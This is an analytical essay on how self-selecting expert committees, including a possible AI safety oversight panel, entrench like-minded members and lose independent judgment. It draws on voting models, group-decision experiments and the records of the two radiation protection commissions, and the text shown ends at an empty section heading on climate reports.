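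Long tenures favour entrenchment because members who expect to stay gain more from controlling future appointments. The one-year terms on Anthropic's trust don't guard against this if trustees are confident of renewal, since they then have as much reason to look ahead as trustees with long terms.

A camp with a slim majority favors its own candidates because a single appointment could end its control. If camp A had four of the five votes, it could admit a talented outsider and still be sure of a majority at the next vacancy. An outsider's chances are therefore worst when the camps are almost balanced, which is also when the committee looks most diverse. However, large majorities may discriminate more than small ones if similarity becomes more valuable as a camp grows, for example because some decisions need a supermajority.

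Entrenchment makes appointments worse, but it has surprisingly little effect on the balance between the camps. These are the long-run averages for the six-seat case, with both camps supplying equally good candidates:

| How the majority chooses | Average seats of the smaller camp | Time when one camp has all six seats |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenches when its majority is slim | 1.0 | 29% |
| Hires the better candidate, prefers its own in a tie | 1.1 | 28% |
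| Hires the better candidate, tosses a coin in a tie | 2.1 | 3% |

Most of the narrowing comes from ties between candidates. A majority that favors its own camp only in ties, and never passes over a better candidate, still leaves the smaller camp with about one seat in six and loses control only about once in 46 appointments. This narrowing would be very hard to prove, because the committee can defend every choice. Ties are probably common on expert panels, since nobody can say for certain whether an excellent lawyer is better than an excellent computer scientist.

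### Quotas, blind selection, overruling and rewards

Moisson and Tirole test several remedies for entrenchment, including a quota that reserves seats for the smaller camp. The quota makes control less valuable, since the majority can no longer fill the committee with its own people. If it is large enough, it may lead the majority to hire on merit. A quota too small to change the majority's behaviour lowers the quality of appointments, because it sometimes forces the committee to take the weaker candidate. But the model leaves out any benefit from hearing a different view, so its results probably understate the value of quotas for a panel whose main purpose is to notice dangers.

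Blind selection hides which camp a candidate belongs to. It improves appointments if the majority would otherwise have used them to preserve its majority, and if the remaining evidence is good enough to judge talent. Blind selection is harder with AI researchers than with violinists, who can audition behind a screen, because a panel can hardly judge a researcher's work without learning her views.

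Hiding candidates' camps only at the shortlist stage can make a committee more likely to reject outsiders. Both people on the shortlist might come from the smaller camp, so a slim majority could lose control however it voted. If members care only slightly more about talent than about similarity, they guard against this by rejecting outsiders whenever they can, even when their majority is large.

Overruling the committee can backfire for the same reason. Suppose an outside authority sometimes discovers that the majority has passed over a better candidate, and appoints that person instead. Without the authority, camp A in the six-seat case is safe as long as it hires its own candidate whenever it is down to three votes out of five. Three votes are no longer safe if the authority might replace that hire with someone else.

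Camp A then has a reason to entrench earlier. Suppose it has four of the five votes and admits a talented outsider, which makes the split 4–2. The next person to leave comes from A two times in three, which would reduce its majority to 3–2. The authority might then impose another outsider, and the next departure could give B control. A can reduce this danger by rejecting the first outsider. When the talent-to-similarity ratio is close to 1, the majority rejects outsiders whatever the size of its majority, and in some cases the authority would get better appointments by promising never to intervene.

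Moisson and Tirole see a real-world example in a study by Moreira and Pérez (2024) of the Pendleton Act, an 1883 law that introduced exams for some jobs in the largest American customs districts. The exams improved the professional backgrounds of the people in those jobs, but discriminatory hiring increased in jobs without exams. This fits the idea of building up a reserve of allies, although officials may simply have given jobs to their friends wherever they still could.

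A supermajority rule can also make entrenchment worse if the authority picks a candidate at random whenever nobody gets enough votes. A slim majority then can't be sure of getting its own candidate in, so a majority tries to build up a reserve of extra members. In Alon and colleagues' model, supermajority rules keep a committee from drifting, but members don't look ahead and so have no reason to build up this reserve.

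Moisson and Tirole think rewards and penalties work best. An authority can pay the organisation for the quality of its members, fine a majority that passes over a better candidate, or embarrass it publicly. These measures make talent more valuable without threatening anybody's control. In the six-seat case with patient members and a ratio of 1.5, talent would have to become about 23% more valuable for members to choose candidates on merit.

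Rewards are harder to use on an AI safety panel because somebody has to measure the quality of its members, and a panel that warns of an unprecedented disaster may not find out for decades whether it was right. If the company under review pays the bonuses, it can also use them to reward leniency, so a measure meant to reduce entrenchment may instead give the company control over the panel.

### How well the models fit AI safety

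Both models assume that every view is well represented among the candidates. Suppose instead that four in five qualified people belong to one school of thought, and that its members hold the median seat and always prefer a candidate from their own school. If two candidates are drawn at random for each seat, someone from the smaller school is appointed only when both candidates belong to it. This happens 4% of the time, although the school makes up a fifth of the pool. Over ten appointments, the chance that nobody from the smaller school is appointed is about two in three, compared with one in nine under a lottery.

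If the larger school dominates the pool this heavily, it has little reason to entrench, because it is in no danger of losing control. But Moisson and Tirole also find that entrenchment becomes more attractive when rejected candidates can apply again, since the majority can turn down a talented outsider now and still hire her later. This may well matter in a small field like AI safety, where the same few people are available year after year.

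Chance may also affect a committee's views. Feldheim and Feldheim (2018), in *Convergence of the Quantile Admission Process with Veto Power*, extend Alon and colleagues' model of a founder's veto to any distribution of opinions among candidates. They prove that for some distributions, the same rule and the same pool can lead to infinitely many different final mixes of opinion. Two panels with identical rules might therefore end up with different views because of a few early appointments, so judging a rule by a single committee is risky.

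The models also assume that members keep the views they had when they joined, but new evidence might change a whole panel's views without any change in membership. Members might also come to agree with their colleagues, which would narrow the panel's range of views faster than appointments alone would. A minority can also gain a vote when a member whom the majority thought was an ally changes sides.

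However, the possibility of such defections may make the majority more cautious. In their appendix, Moisson and Tirole consider candidates who seem to belong to the majority's camp but really belong to the other. Even a majority with every vote then faces some risk of losing control through a run of bad luck, and it rejects all outsiders if talent is worth only slightly more than similarity. A panel that worries about its members' loyalty could therefore become narrower than one that takes it for granted.

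Poor judgment of outsiders' talent probably matters most in AI safety. Suppose members can recognise talent only in their own camp. They take their own candidate if he is talented, and otherwise have to guess whether the outsider is any better. In the six-seat example, suppose half of all candidates are talented. When the majority's own candidate is mediocre, the outsider has a 40% chance of being talented, so members value her 0.4 times as much as a talented colleague. If the talent-to-similarity ratio is below 2.5, they value her less than a mediocre ally, and the majority never admits an outsider again. At a ratio of 2, the committee could have kept hiring on merit if its members had been able to judge everybody equally well.

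Reliable information about talent, such as test scores, would solve this problem. But AI safety experts disagree about what counts as evidence, so they may also disagree about what counts as talent. Members may not be able to tell good work from bad outside their own fields, as when an experimentalist assesses a study of political institutions or a political scientist assesses a test for deception. They could ask a reputable outsider from the candidate's field, but they would still have to decide whom to ask.

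AI safety also has more than two camps. In their appendix, Moisson and Tirole briefly consider three, with one in the centre and one on either side. A side camp needs a majority of its own to entrench itself, whereas the centre can ally with the smaller side camp to keep the larger one out. So a small camp may have some influence as an ally, although it still depends on the centre's goodwill.

A majority may have a selfish reason to admit people who disagree with it. In *Managing Diversity to Attract Talent* (Moisson and Tirole, 2026), talented candidates have other options, and before accepting an offer they consider how good their future colleagues would be and how many would be from their own camp. A very talented dissenter may refuse to be the only one on a panel. If the majority wants her badly enough, it may first admit less talented people from her camp so that she will join.

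This works only while the organisation is still good enough and diverse enough to win such people back. Below a tipping point, the majority gives up and hires from its own camp, and both quality and diversity decline. A quota can prevent this decline if the organisation is just short of the point where it would recruit outsiders voluntarily. If it struggles to attract talented people even from the majority's own camp, the quota can leave it unable to attract anyone good.

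## What does a committee lose when its members think alike?

When a committee's members think alike, they tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, so the committee loses much of the benefit of having several members. Twelve people who trust the same methods and read the same evidence may provide little more information than three people who trust different methods and read different evidence. However, like-minded people understand each other quickly and do some jobs better. These effects don't depend on who appointed the members.

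### Majorities and shared mistakes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem that helps explain why a committee can judge better than its individual members. Suppose a group votes between two options, only one of which is correct, and each member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Suppose also that one member's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. If each member is right 62% of the time, the majority is right 80% of the time in a group of eleven and 99% in a group of 101.

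Real votes are seldom independent in this way, even if members vote in secret and never speak to each other, because members usually share evidence, methods and assumptions. Whatever misleads one of them tends to mislead the others. Suppose each member has a 70% chance of being right on the four questions out of five where the evidence is sound, and a 30% chance on the fifth, where it is misleading. Each member is still right 62% of the time overall, but a majority of eleven is now right only 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 80%. No larger group can do better than 80%, because adding members makes the wrong answer more likely to win on the misleading questions.

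Adding people from elsewhere doesn't always help, because they may be less competent. Three independent experts who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. If two people join who are each right only 55% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. The newcomers improve the vote only if each is right more than two-thirds of the time. At least for a committee that settles questions by voting, this supports the argument that existing members should choose new ones, since they can recognise competence.

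### How many opinions does a committee really have?

The effective number of independent judgments shows how much information a committee loses through shared errors. For n members whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A correlation of 0 means that one member's error gives no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The formula concerns the precision of an average. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) traces it to earlier work. If members estimate a quantity independently and equally well, the average of n estimates has 1/n of the variance of a single estimate. If their errors have correlation ρ, the average has (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of that variance. The effective number is the number of independent estimates that would give an equally precise average.

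Twelve members with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 12/4.3, or about 2.8, independent members. Enlarging the committee hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3 here, and a hundred members would nearly reach that limit. Six equally able members with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 4 independent ones, which is more than a committee of any size can reach with a correlation of 0.3.

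Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. According to INSEAD Knowledge, ten similar experts may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones, and their closely bunched forecasts can make a question look more settled than it is.

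The loss depends on whether members' errors are correlated, not on whether their opinions are. Members who agree because the evidence is clear and correct lose nothing by agreeing. But nobody can measure a panel's errors about AI catastrophe until the right answers are known, so the figure of 0.3 is only an illustration.

The correlation can be high on questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models from seven model families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine gave only about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Their judgments were not independent even though the models came from different families, and the same may be true of a human panel drawn from different professions.

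Shared evidence may be a large part of the reason. Broomell and Budescu modelled the agreement between judges and found that it depends heavily on how closely the pieces of evidence they use are correlated. Members from different professions therefore risk thinking alike when they all rely on the same company's briefings.

### How a danger goes unnoticed

A panel that looks for dangers may need only one member to notice each one, so an average or a vote is a poor model of how it works. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of noticing a particular danger. If twelve members judge independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7¹², or 1.4%. If they belong to three schools of thought with four people each, and the members of a school always notice or miss the danger together, the chance rises to 0.7³, or 34%. If all twelve belong to one school, it is 70%, the same as for one person working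 alone.

The three-school case agrees with the formula for the effective number. Two members picked at random have a 27% chance of coming from the same school, so the average correlation is 0.27 and the twelve members are equivalent to exactly three independent ones.

A committee whose members think independently also raises more false alarms. In the last column of this table, each member is assumed to have a 5% chance of seeing a danger that doesn't exist.

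| Twelve members | Real danger missed | At least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1.4% | 46% |
| Three schools of four | 34% | 14% |
| Eleven from one school, one from another | 49% | 10% |
| All from one school | 70% | 5% |

A single outsider reduces the chance of missing the danger from 70% to 49%. Even an outsider with a 10% chance of noticing it would lower the figure to 63%, whereas a twelfth member with the same blind spots as the other eleven adds nothing. Members of a real school don't all think exactly alike, so the 70% is probably too high. The false alarms do little harm if the panel can investigate each one in an afternoon, but if it delayed a product over every alarm, people might soon stop listening to it.

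### Can difference make up for ability?

The best-known argument for choosing group members for diversity rather than ability comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated a search for the best of 2,000 answers, arranged in a ring and given random values between 0 and 100. Each problem solver had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved forward by one of them whenever this led to a better answer. When one solver got stuck, the next continued from the same place, until nobody in the group could find an improvement.

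Across 50 trials with steps of up to 12, groups of the ten best individual solvers reached an average value of 92.6, while groups of ten solvers picked at random reached 94.5. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. They assumed that no solver ever makes an answer worse, that no solver always finds the best answer, and that someone in the pool can improve any answer short of the best. They also assumed that one solver is better on average than each of the others. A large enough group drawn at random will then always find the best answer, because for every imperfect answer it will include someone who can improve it. But a group of only the top performers from an enormous crowd will consist of copies of the single best solver, who all fail on the same problems.

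The mathematician Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the paper's theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The correction adds the assumption that no two answers are equally good. The theorem then amounts to saying that a group containing everyone beats many copies of one person. With six solvers, for example, it might compare fifty random picks, with repeats allowed, to the best fifty of 10,000 such picks, which would almost certainly all be the same solver. An employer can't hire this way because there aren't thousands of identical copies of each applicant.

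Thompson also reran the simulation and concluded that the random groups did well because they were random, not because they were diverse. The most diverse groups possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median random group.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) accepted the correction to the theorem but regarded the simulation as the main evidence. In their version, nine random solvers beat the nine best in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They traced Thompson's result to a weakness in the measure of diversity, which compares step sizes position by position. By this measure, a solver with steps 5, 6 and 9 is completely different from one with steps 9, 5 and 6, although both try the same three steps. Groups that covered as many different steps as possible did significantly better than random ones, so randomness was not the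 explanation.

However, Grim and colleagues also found that the result depends on the type of problem. In the original simulation, a solver who does well on one problem is no more likely than anyone else to do well on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. When the researchers gave neighbouring answers similar values, the same kinds of solver did well across problems, as real experts do. Groups of the best solvers then scored slightly higher than random groups, for example 0.760 against 0.756. Random groups did better again when solvers had a wider range of steps to choose from.

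In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) proved an opposing theorem in which ability beats diversity, using assumptions that exclude identical copies of solvers. Romaniega also drew attention to Hong and Page's assumption that all solvers agree on which of two answers is better, so that everybody in their relay recognises an improvement as soon as somebody finds it. This assumption is a particular problem for AI safety, where an experimentalist may regard a political scientist's contribution as a step backwards.

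A modest lesson of Hong and Page's work still holds. As Mayo-Wilson puts it, picking the best individuals is not always the same as picking the best team. A panel should therefore consider what a candidate would add to its existing members. But the models don't show how much ability it should give up to gain a different approach. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models provide no reliable evidence of when.

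### Facts that never come up

All these calculations assume that members tell each other what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested this assumption with groups of four students choosing the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. Groups in which every student read all the information chose A 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

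In other groups, each student read all of candidate A's bad points but only two of the good ones. In one version, they also read all of candidate B's good points and only one of the bad ones. The four students together still had every fact, so they could have worked out that A was the best candidate. Instead, they tended to choose whoever had the most support before the discussion began. The researchers tested what the students remembered and found that the discussion had mostly preserved their distorted view of the candidates.

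Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. If each student has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer. On a safety panel, an expert with an unusual threat model probably knows things nobody else does, and both effects work against her.

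This can happen even if nobody feels pressure to agree. Groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis made famous in 1972, is a different problem, in which members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to preserve its unity. Janis relied on a few historical cases, such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Such cases can show how a group went wrong, but not how often close-knit groups do so.

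The evidence on unshared facts, which only some members know, is much stronger. In 2012 Lu and colleagues combined 65 experiments on the subject, and *Quality of group decisions by board members* reports their finding that groups often fail to share members' specialist information. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

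The bias seems to be strongest when a question calls for judgment and has no clearly correct answer, according to the University of Kansas' *Shared Information Bias*. It is also stronger when members want to finish quickly. Both conditions would apply to a panel that had a few days to decide whether a new AI system was safe to release.

### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

A panel with no dissenters can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking in the group than someone playing the part. This suggests that a panel can't fully replace its last member who believes in a threat model by asking a colleague to argue for it.

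Assigned dissent still seems better than none. In an experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked. They also had more personal conflict, which could make it harder to carry out their decisions. According to the paper, the benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to discover. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues also found that a formal advocacy procedure led groups to discuss more information than they did in unstructured conversation, including facts only one member knew.

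These experiments mostly involve small temporary groups solving a problem with a known best answer. Experts who serve together for years have more time to learn who knows what, but also more reason to avoid annoying each other. The experiments are evidence that groups overlook what one member knows, but they are a weaker guide to how often a standing panel would do so.

### When like-minded groups do better

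Hong and Page acknowledge that people from different backgrounds often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust in each other. Experts from different fields may spend the first hour of a meeting discovering that they use the same word for different things, which matters if a panel has only a day to respond to an incident. Hong and Page suggest that organisations look for people who describe problems in similar ways but use different methods to solve them.

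Knowing each other can also help members share information. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked small groups to identify the culprit in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When each member had clues that nobody else had, groups in which at least two people knew each other did best, because they pooled what they knew. People can know each other well without thinking alike, so a panel can get this benefit by keeping members from rival schools of thought together for some time.

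Keeping the same members together can narrow their range of views, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that discussion makes members better informed but also more alike, since they come to rely on the same sources. Diverse groups gain most from discussion because their members have more to tell each other, but this advantage may shrink over several years as members share what they know.

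Like-minded experts have the clearest advantage on familiar, repetitive work. Interviewed by Farrell in *Diversity isn't just about justice*, Page gave the example of chopping wood. If one person can fell ten trees an hour and another eight, together they fell eighteen, and the way to get more wood is to hire faster choppers. Some of a safety panel's work is a little like this, such as checking whether a company ran every test its own policy requires. A team of engineers with the same training may well be the best choice for that job, but they are a much riskier choice for deciding which tests the policy should have included.

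## What do scientific committees show?

Scientists on committees tend to favour people they know and research like their own, but they also judge such research better than outsiders do. It is much harder to show that a committee reaches worse conclusions because it chooses its own members. Two international commissions on radiation choose their own members, and critics have long accused both of admitting only one school of thought. Outside reviewers have largely agreed with one commission's science but are more divided about the other's.

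### A commission that elects its successors

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends how much ionising radiation workers, patients and the public may receive. This radiation, which includes X-rays and the emissions of nuclear fuel, has enough energy to damage DNA. ICRP can't make law, but according to its *Governance* page, most countries' laws closely follow its recommendations.

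The Main Commission governs the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) and approves every report. ICRP (2025) called it "a self-perpetuating board" that chooses its successors by formal election. Eight of the thirteen people it chose for 2025 to 2029 were already members, including the chair and vice-chair. The US health secretary dismissed all of the country's vaccine advisers in 2025, but no minister can do that to the Main Commission.

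D'Arrigo (2006), in *Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service on ICRP's proposed 2006 recommendations*, called ICRP "a closed, self perpetuating body, without nuclear power critics". D'Arrigo wrote for an American anti-nuclear group, which objected to a proposal to let regulators exempt very weak sources of radioactivity from control. The group argued that ICRP has no authority to decide for the public that a risk is trivial, and complained that ICRP had ignored the group's nominees for its work on protecting animals and plants. The European Committee on Radiation Risk (2026), a group of critics with no official status, still calls ICRP "self-selected".

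The argument about trivial risks is good whatever the science turns out to be. ICRP acknowledges that its system rests on value judgements as well as evidence. A physicist can estimate how many extra cancers a dose will cause, but has no special knowledge of how many are acceptable. If everyone on a commission takes nuclear power for granted, they may decide how many are acceptable without noticing that other people would decide differently.

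ICRP's main concession to outsiders is to let them comment on its drafts. ICRP says public consultation is now required for all reports in its journal, but the commission decides what to do with the comments. When it consulted on its advice about large nuclear accidents, 251 of the 308 comments came from the general public, many from Japan. Some citizens wanted ICRP to postpone the advice because the Fukushima accident was not over, but it published the document with only minor changes.

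Industry influence is a separate accusation. In 2022, more than half of ICRP's grant income came from public bodies, and about 5% came from Bruce Power, which runs a nuclear power station in Canada.

### Putting the critics on a panel

In 2001 Britain's environment minister, Michael Meacher, set up a committee called CERRIE to test the critics' scientific claims about the risks of radioactive substances that people breathe in or swallow. Unusually, he gave seats to people with completely opposed views. CERRIE reported to COMARE, a committee of doctors and scientists that advises the government on radiation and health. COMARE's *Ninth Report* (2004) describes what happened.

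CERRIE's members agreed that scientists had paid too little attention to uncertainty. They thought estimates of the dose from a swallowed or inhaled substance could be wrong by a factor of two or three in good cases and well over ten in bad ones. COMARE accepted that the uncertainty might be about tenfold and hoped ICRP would reconsider it. Two members went much further. The Low Level Radiation Campaign, which was represented on the panel, claims on its page about the *Minority Report of CERRIE* that official models underestimate the risks by a factor of at least 100 and possibly 1,000.

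To check this claim, COMARE asked for a comparison with survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, whose cancers are the main basis for ICRP's estimates. The researchers looked at three groups who had taken in large amounts of radioactive material: villagers on the Techa River in Russia, workers at the Russian nuclear plant Mayak, and plutonium workers at Sellafield in England. A ratio of 1 in this table means that radiation carried the same risk of leukaemia for a group as for the bomb survivors.

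| Group | Best estimates of the ratio | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mayak nuclear workers | 0.3 to 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Techa River villagers, all ages | 1.1 to 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Plutonium workers at Sellafield | 4.8 | 14.3 |

If the two members had been right, these ratios would have been in the hundreds. COMARE concluded that the Techa and Mayak results ruled out errors of that size. It also asked a specialist about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. A large British study had found no link between radon and childhood leukaemia, and the specialist calculated that the study would have detected any effect more than about six times as large as ICRP's model predicts.

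According to COMARE, the panel's two dissenters agreed to the joint report, then wrote a long report of their own and withdrew their agreement when their colleagues wouldn't accept the new report. The dissenters' side blames "last minute intimidation by Government lawyers" for keeping their views out of the joint report. *CERRIE Minority Report 2004* (Bramhall, Busby and Dorfman, 2004) has a foreword by Meacher, who was "deeply disappointed" that a separate report had been necessary. COMARE admitted that the joint report did not always make clear why members disagreed.

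CERRIE still suggests that a panel can learn something from critics whose main claim is wrong. The panel, which included the dissenters, did not accept their figure of 100 to 1,000, but it stated plainly that the uncertainties were large and that experts had neglected them. COMARE thought the exercise worked very well for bringing controversies into the open but failed to produce consensus.

Other reviewers also support ICRP's science. Britain's Health Protection Agency found that the data did not support claims of gross underestimation. It relied partly on reviews by a United Nations committee whose members are chosen by governments. In the United States, the National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* came from a panel chosen "with regard for appropriate balance". In 2006 that panel endorsed the assumption, also used by ICRP, that cancer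 risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe.

These bodies have different appointment rules, so their agreement is evidence that ICRP's estimates don't depend on who elects its members. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because the bodies all draw on the same small field. COMARE notes that most radiation scientists broadly accept ICRP's principles, so a commission chosen by lottery from those scientists would probably accept them too.

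Other qualified critics think ICRP is too cautious. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine argued jointly that its assumption about low doses probably exaggerates the danger. The Academy of Sciences, like ICRP, chooses its own members, so two self-selecting bodies in neighbouring fields reached different conclusions from much of the same evidence.

ICRP has also changed its mind. Between 1977 and 1990 it raised its estimate of the cancer risk from radiation four- to fivefold, and in 1990 it cut the limit for workers from 50 units a year to an average of 20. A major reason was that scientists had recalculated the doses the Japanese survivors received. D'Arrigo and a colleague, in their comments, quote the European Environment Agency, which called the change "a belated response". Choosing its own members did not stop ICRP from accepting strong evidence, but nobody knows whether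 a more mixed commission would have accepted it sooner.

### The dispute over mobile phones

The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) sets guidelines for weaker radiation, such as the radio waves from mobile phones. Under the *Statutes of the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2025), the sitting members elect new and continuing members by simple majority in a secret ballot. Terms last four years, and members should normally serve no more than three. Each term should normally bring in three to five new members.

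On a commission of fourteen, eight members who agree could in principle decide every seat, including the seats held by the other six. The limit of five newcomers makes a sudden takeover unlikely, but it also slows any attempt to bring in other views. The commission itself can make exceptions to these norms.

Outsiders have some influence over the candidate pool. The International Radiation Protection Association and its national societies can nominate people, and ICNIRP can also invite public authorities to do so. ICNIRP's *Commission Election*, the call for the 2024–2028 term, required each nominee to undergo a screening of declared interests before entering the pool. This should keep out employees of phone companies, but it might also keep out a scientist who advises a campaign against phone masts. Under the statutes, ICNIRP itself judges whose interests compromise its independence.

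Critics accuse ICNIRP of admitting only people who hold the thermal view, that the only proven harm from radio waves at ordinary frequencies comes from heating the body. After the 2023 election, the newsletter Microwave News asked whether ICNIRP had considered anyone who disagrees. It added that most members stay for the full twelve years, and that Russia and China have no members although both have large research programmes and stricter limits. In *Self-Referencing Authorships Behind the ICNIRP 2020 Radiation Protection Guidelines*, Nordhagen and Flydal (2022) traced the reviews that ICNIRP cited to a network of co-authors with 17 researchers at its core, many of them linked to ICNIRP.

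ICNIRP stresses that its members represent neither their countries nor their employers, that it publishes their declarations of interests, and that it invites nominations openly. These policies address the criticism that industry influences the commission better than the criticism that its members think alike.

Independent reviewers are more divided over ICNIRP's advice than over ICRP's. In 2023 an expert committee appointed by the European Commission found no moderate or strong evidence of harm below the existing European limits, which follow ICNIRP's advice. But in 2018 the US National Toxicology Program reported clear evidence that heavy exposure to phone radiation caused heart tumours in male rats. ICNIRP reviewed that experiment and an Italian one and decided that neither justified changing its guidelines. In a later review for the World Health Organization, Mevissen and colleagues (2025)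 found that the animal evidence was strongest for the same kind of heart tumour and for a brain tumour.

Another review for the World Health Organization, from 2024, found that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer in people. Its lead author was Ken Karipidis, whom EMF-Portal lists as ICNIRP's vice-chair for 2024 to 2028, so the review can't count as independent confirmation, though it may well be right.

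The rats received much more radiation than phone users do, so none of this shows that ICNIRP's limits are unsafe. Part of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much animal experiments should count when studies of people are reassuring. No measurement will settle that question, and a committee's composition could matter most in disagreements of this kind.

### When a lottery picks the evaluators

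We can't tell from either commission's record how it would have decided under another appointment rule. Spain unintentionally provided a better test of part of the problem. From 2002 to 2006, academics there who wanted to become associate or full professors first had to pass a national evaluation. A lottery picked the seven evaluators from eligible professors in the field, so chance determined whether a candidate faced a friend or a stranger.

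*The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) examines more than 30,000 applications from this system. Candidates were about 50% more likely to succeed if the lottery had put a close contact on the committee, such as their thesis supervisor, a co-author or a colleague from their own university. A weaker tie, such as having served together on a student's thesis committee, raised their chances by about 20%. A candidate who would otherwise have had a 10% chance would therefore have had 15% with a close contact and 12% with a weaker one.

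Evaluators might simply know more about people they have worked with. Zinovyeva and Bagues tested this by following the candidates' later research. Candidates who passed with a close contact on the committee went on to publish less than others who passed, which points to favouritism. Those who passed with a weaker tie did at least as well as the others, so their evaluators seem to have used their extra knowledge properly.

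This is strong evidence that committee members favour people close to them. But a supervisor may back a former student out of loyalty even if they have disagreed for years, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from shared ideas. The Spanish evaluators also weren't choosing future members of their own committee, so they had no seats to protect. Formal models of entrenchment suggest that people with seats to protect would behave worse.

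Teplitskiy and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing for schools of thought in *The Sociology of Scientific Validity*. They studied almost 8,000 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE, a journal that asks reviewers to judge only whether a paper is sound, not how important it is. Reviewers still rated manuscripts about 0.11 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer they were to the authors in the co-authorship network. Teplitskiy and colleagues think a likely reason is that closely connected researchers agree about which methods are valid. However, editors chose these reviewers and may have picked closely connected ones for papers the editors already liked.

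### What experts know about their own field

A committee that kept out everyone with a connection to the candidates would also lose knowledge. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) tried to measure both the bias and the knowledge that connections bring, using about 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Panels of scientists score these applications. Some reviewers serve on a panel for several years, while others come for a single meeting and probably have less influence.

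Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work. Good scientists get more citations, so Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but differed in how many of those reviewers were long-serving members, whose opinions are likely to carry more weight. One more long-serving member close to the applicant increased the chance of funding by a few per cent, even when the applications were of similar quality.

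The panels were also better at telling good applications from bad ones in their members' own areas, where the link between an application's quality and its success was roughly 30% stronger. The benefit of the members' knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Li estimated that the quality of the research the panels funded would have fallen by 2% to 3% if they had ignored these connections.

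This supports the argument that experts should choose experts, but Li had to measure quality by publications and citations. If a school of thought mostly cites its own members, a panel from that school will look well informed when it funds them. A bias of a few per cent also matters more when a committee chooses its own successors, because each choice changes who makes the next one. At the National Institutes of Health, staff choose the reviewers, so a panel's preferences don't directly affect its future membership.

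In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers each score 15 short medical research proposals without knowing who had written them. The researchers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. They also gave lower scores to very unusual ideas. The contrast with the other studies may mean that experts favor people and approaches they identify with, rather than their subject as a whole. If so, an application that looks unfamiliar would be at a disadvantage with almost any panel.

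### After a leading scientist dies

A school of thought can dominate a field without controlling any formal appointments. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* The title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. The researchers started with nearly 13,000 elite life scientists, identified 452 who had died while still active, and compared those scientists' specialities with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

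After a star scientist died, former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the star's speciality, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Apparently they could have made useful contributions earlier but stayed away while the star was there.

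When they died, few of the stars were in a position to block rivals' grants or papers, so direct obstruction can't be the main reason newcomers had stayed away. The newcomers may have expected to lose an argument with a famous opponent, or found the subject too thoroughly covered. But fewer of them arrived where the star's surviving collaborators sat on grant panels and editorial boards, or where researchers in the speciality were closely connected.

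This suggests that one vacancy on a committee may not make much room for dissent if the departing member's allies hold the other seats. It also makes dissent look scarcer than it is. A panel that invites critics to apply and gets no applications may conclude that no good critics exist, when they may only be waiting for somebody to leave.

### Who writes the climate reports?

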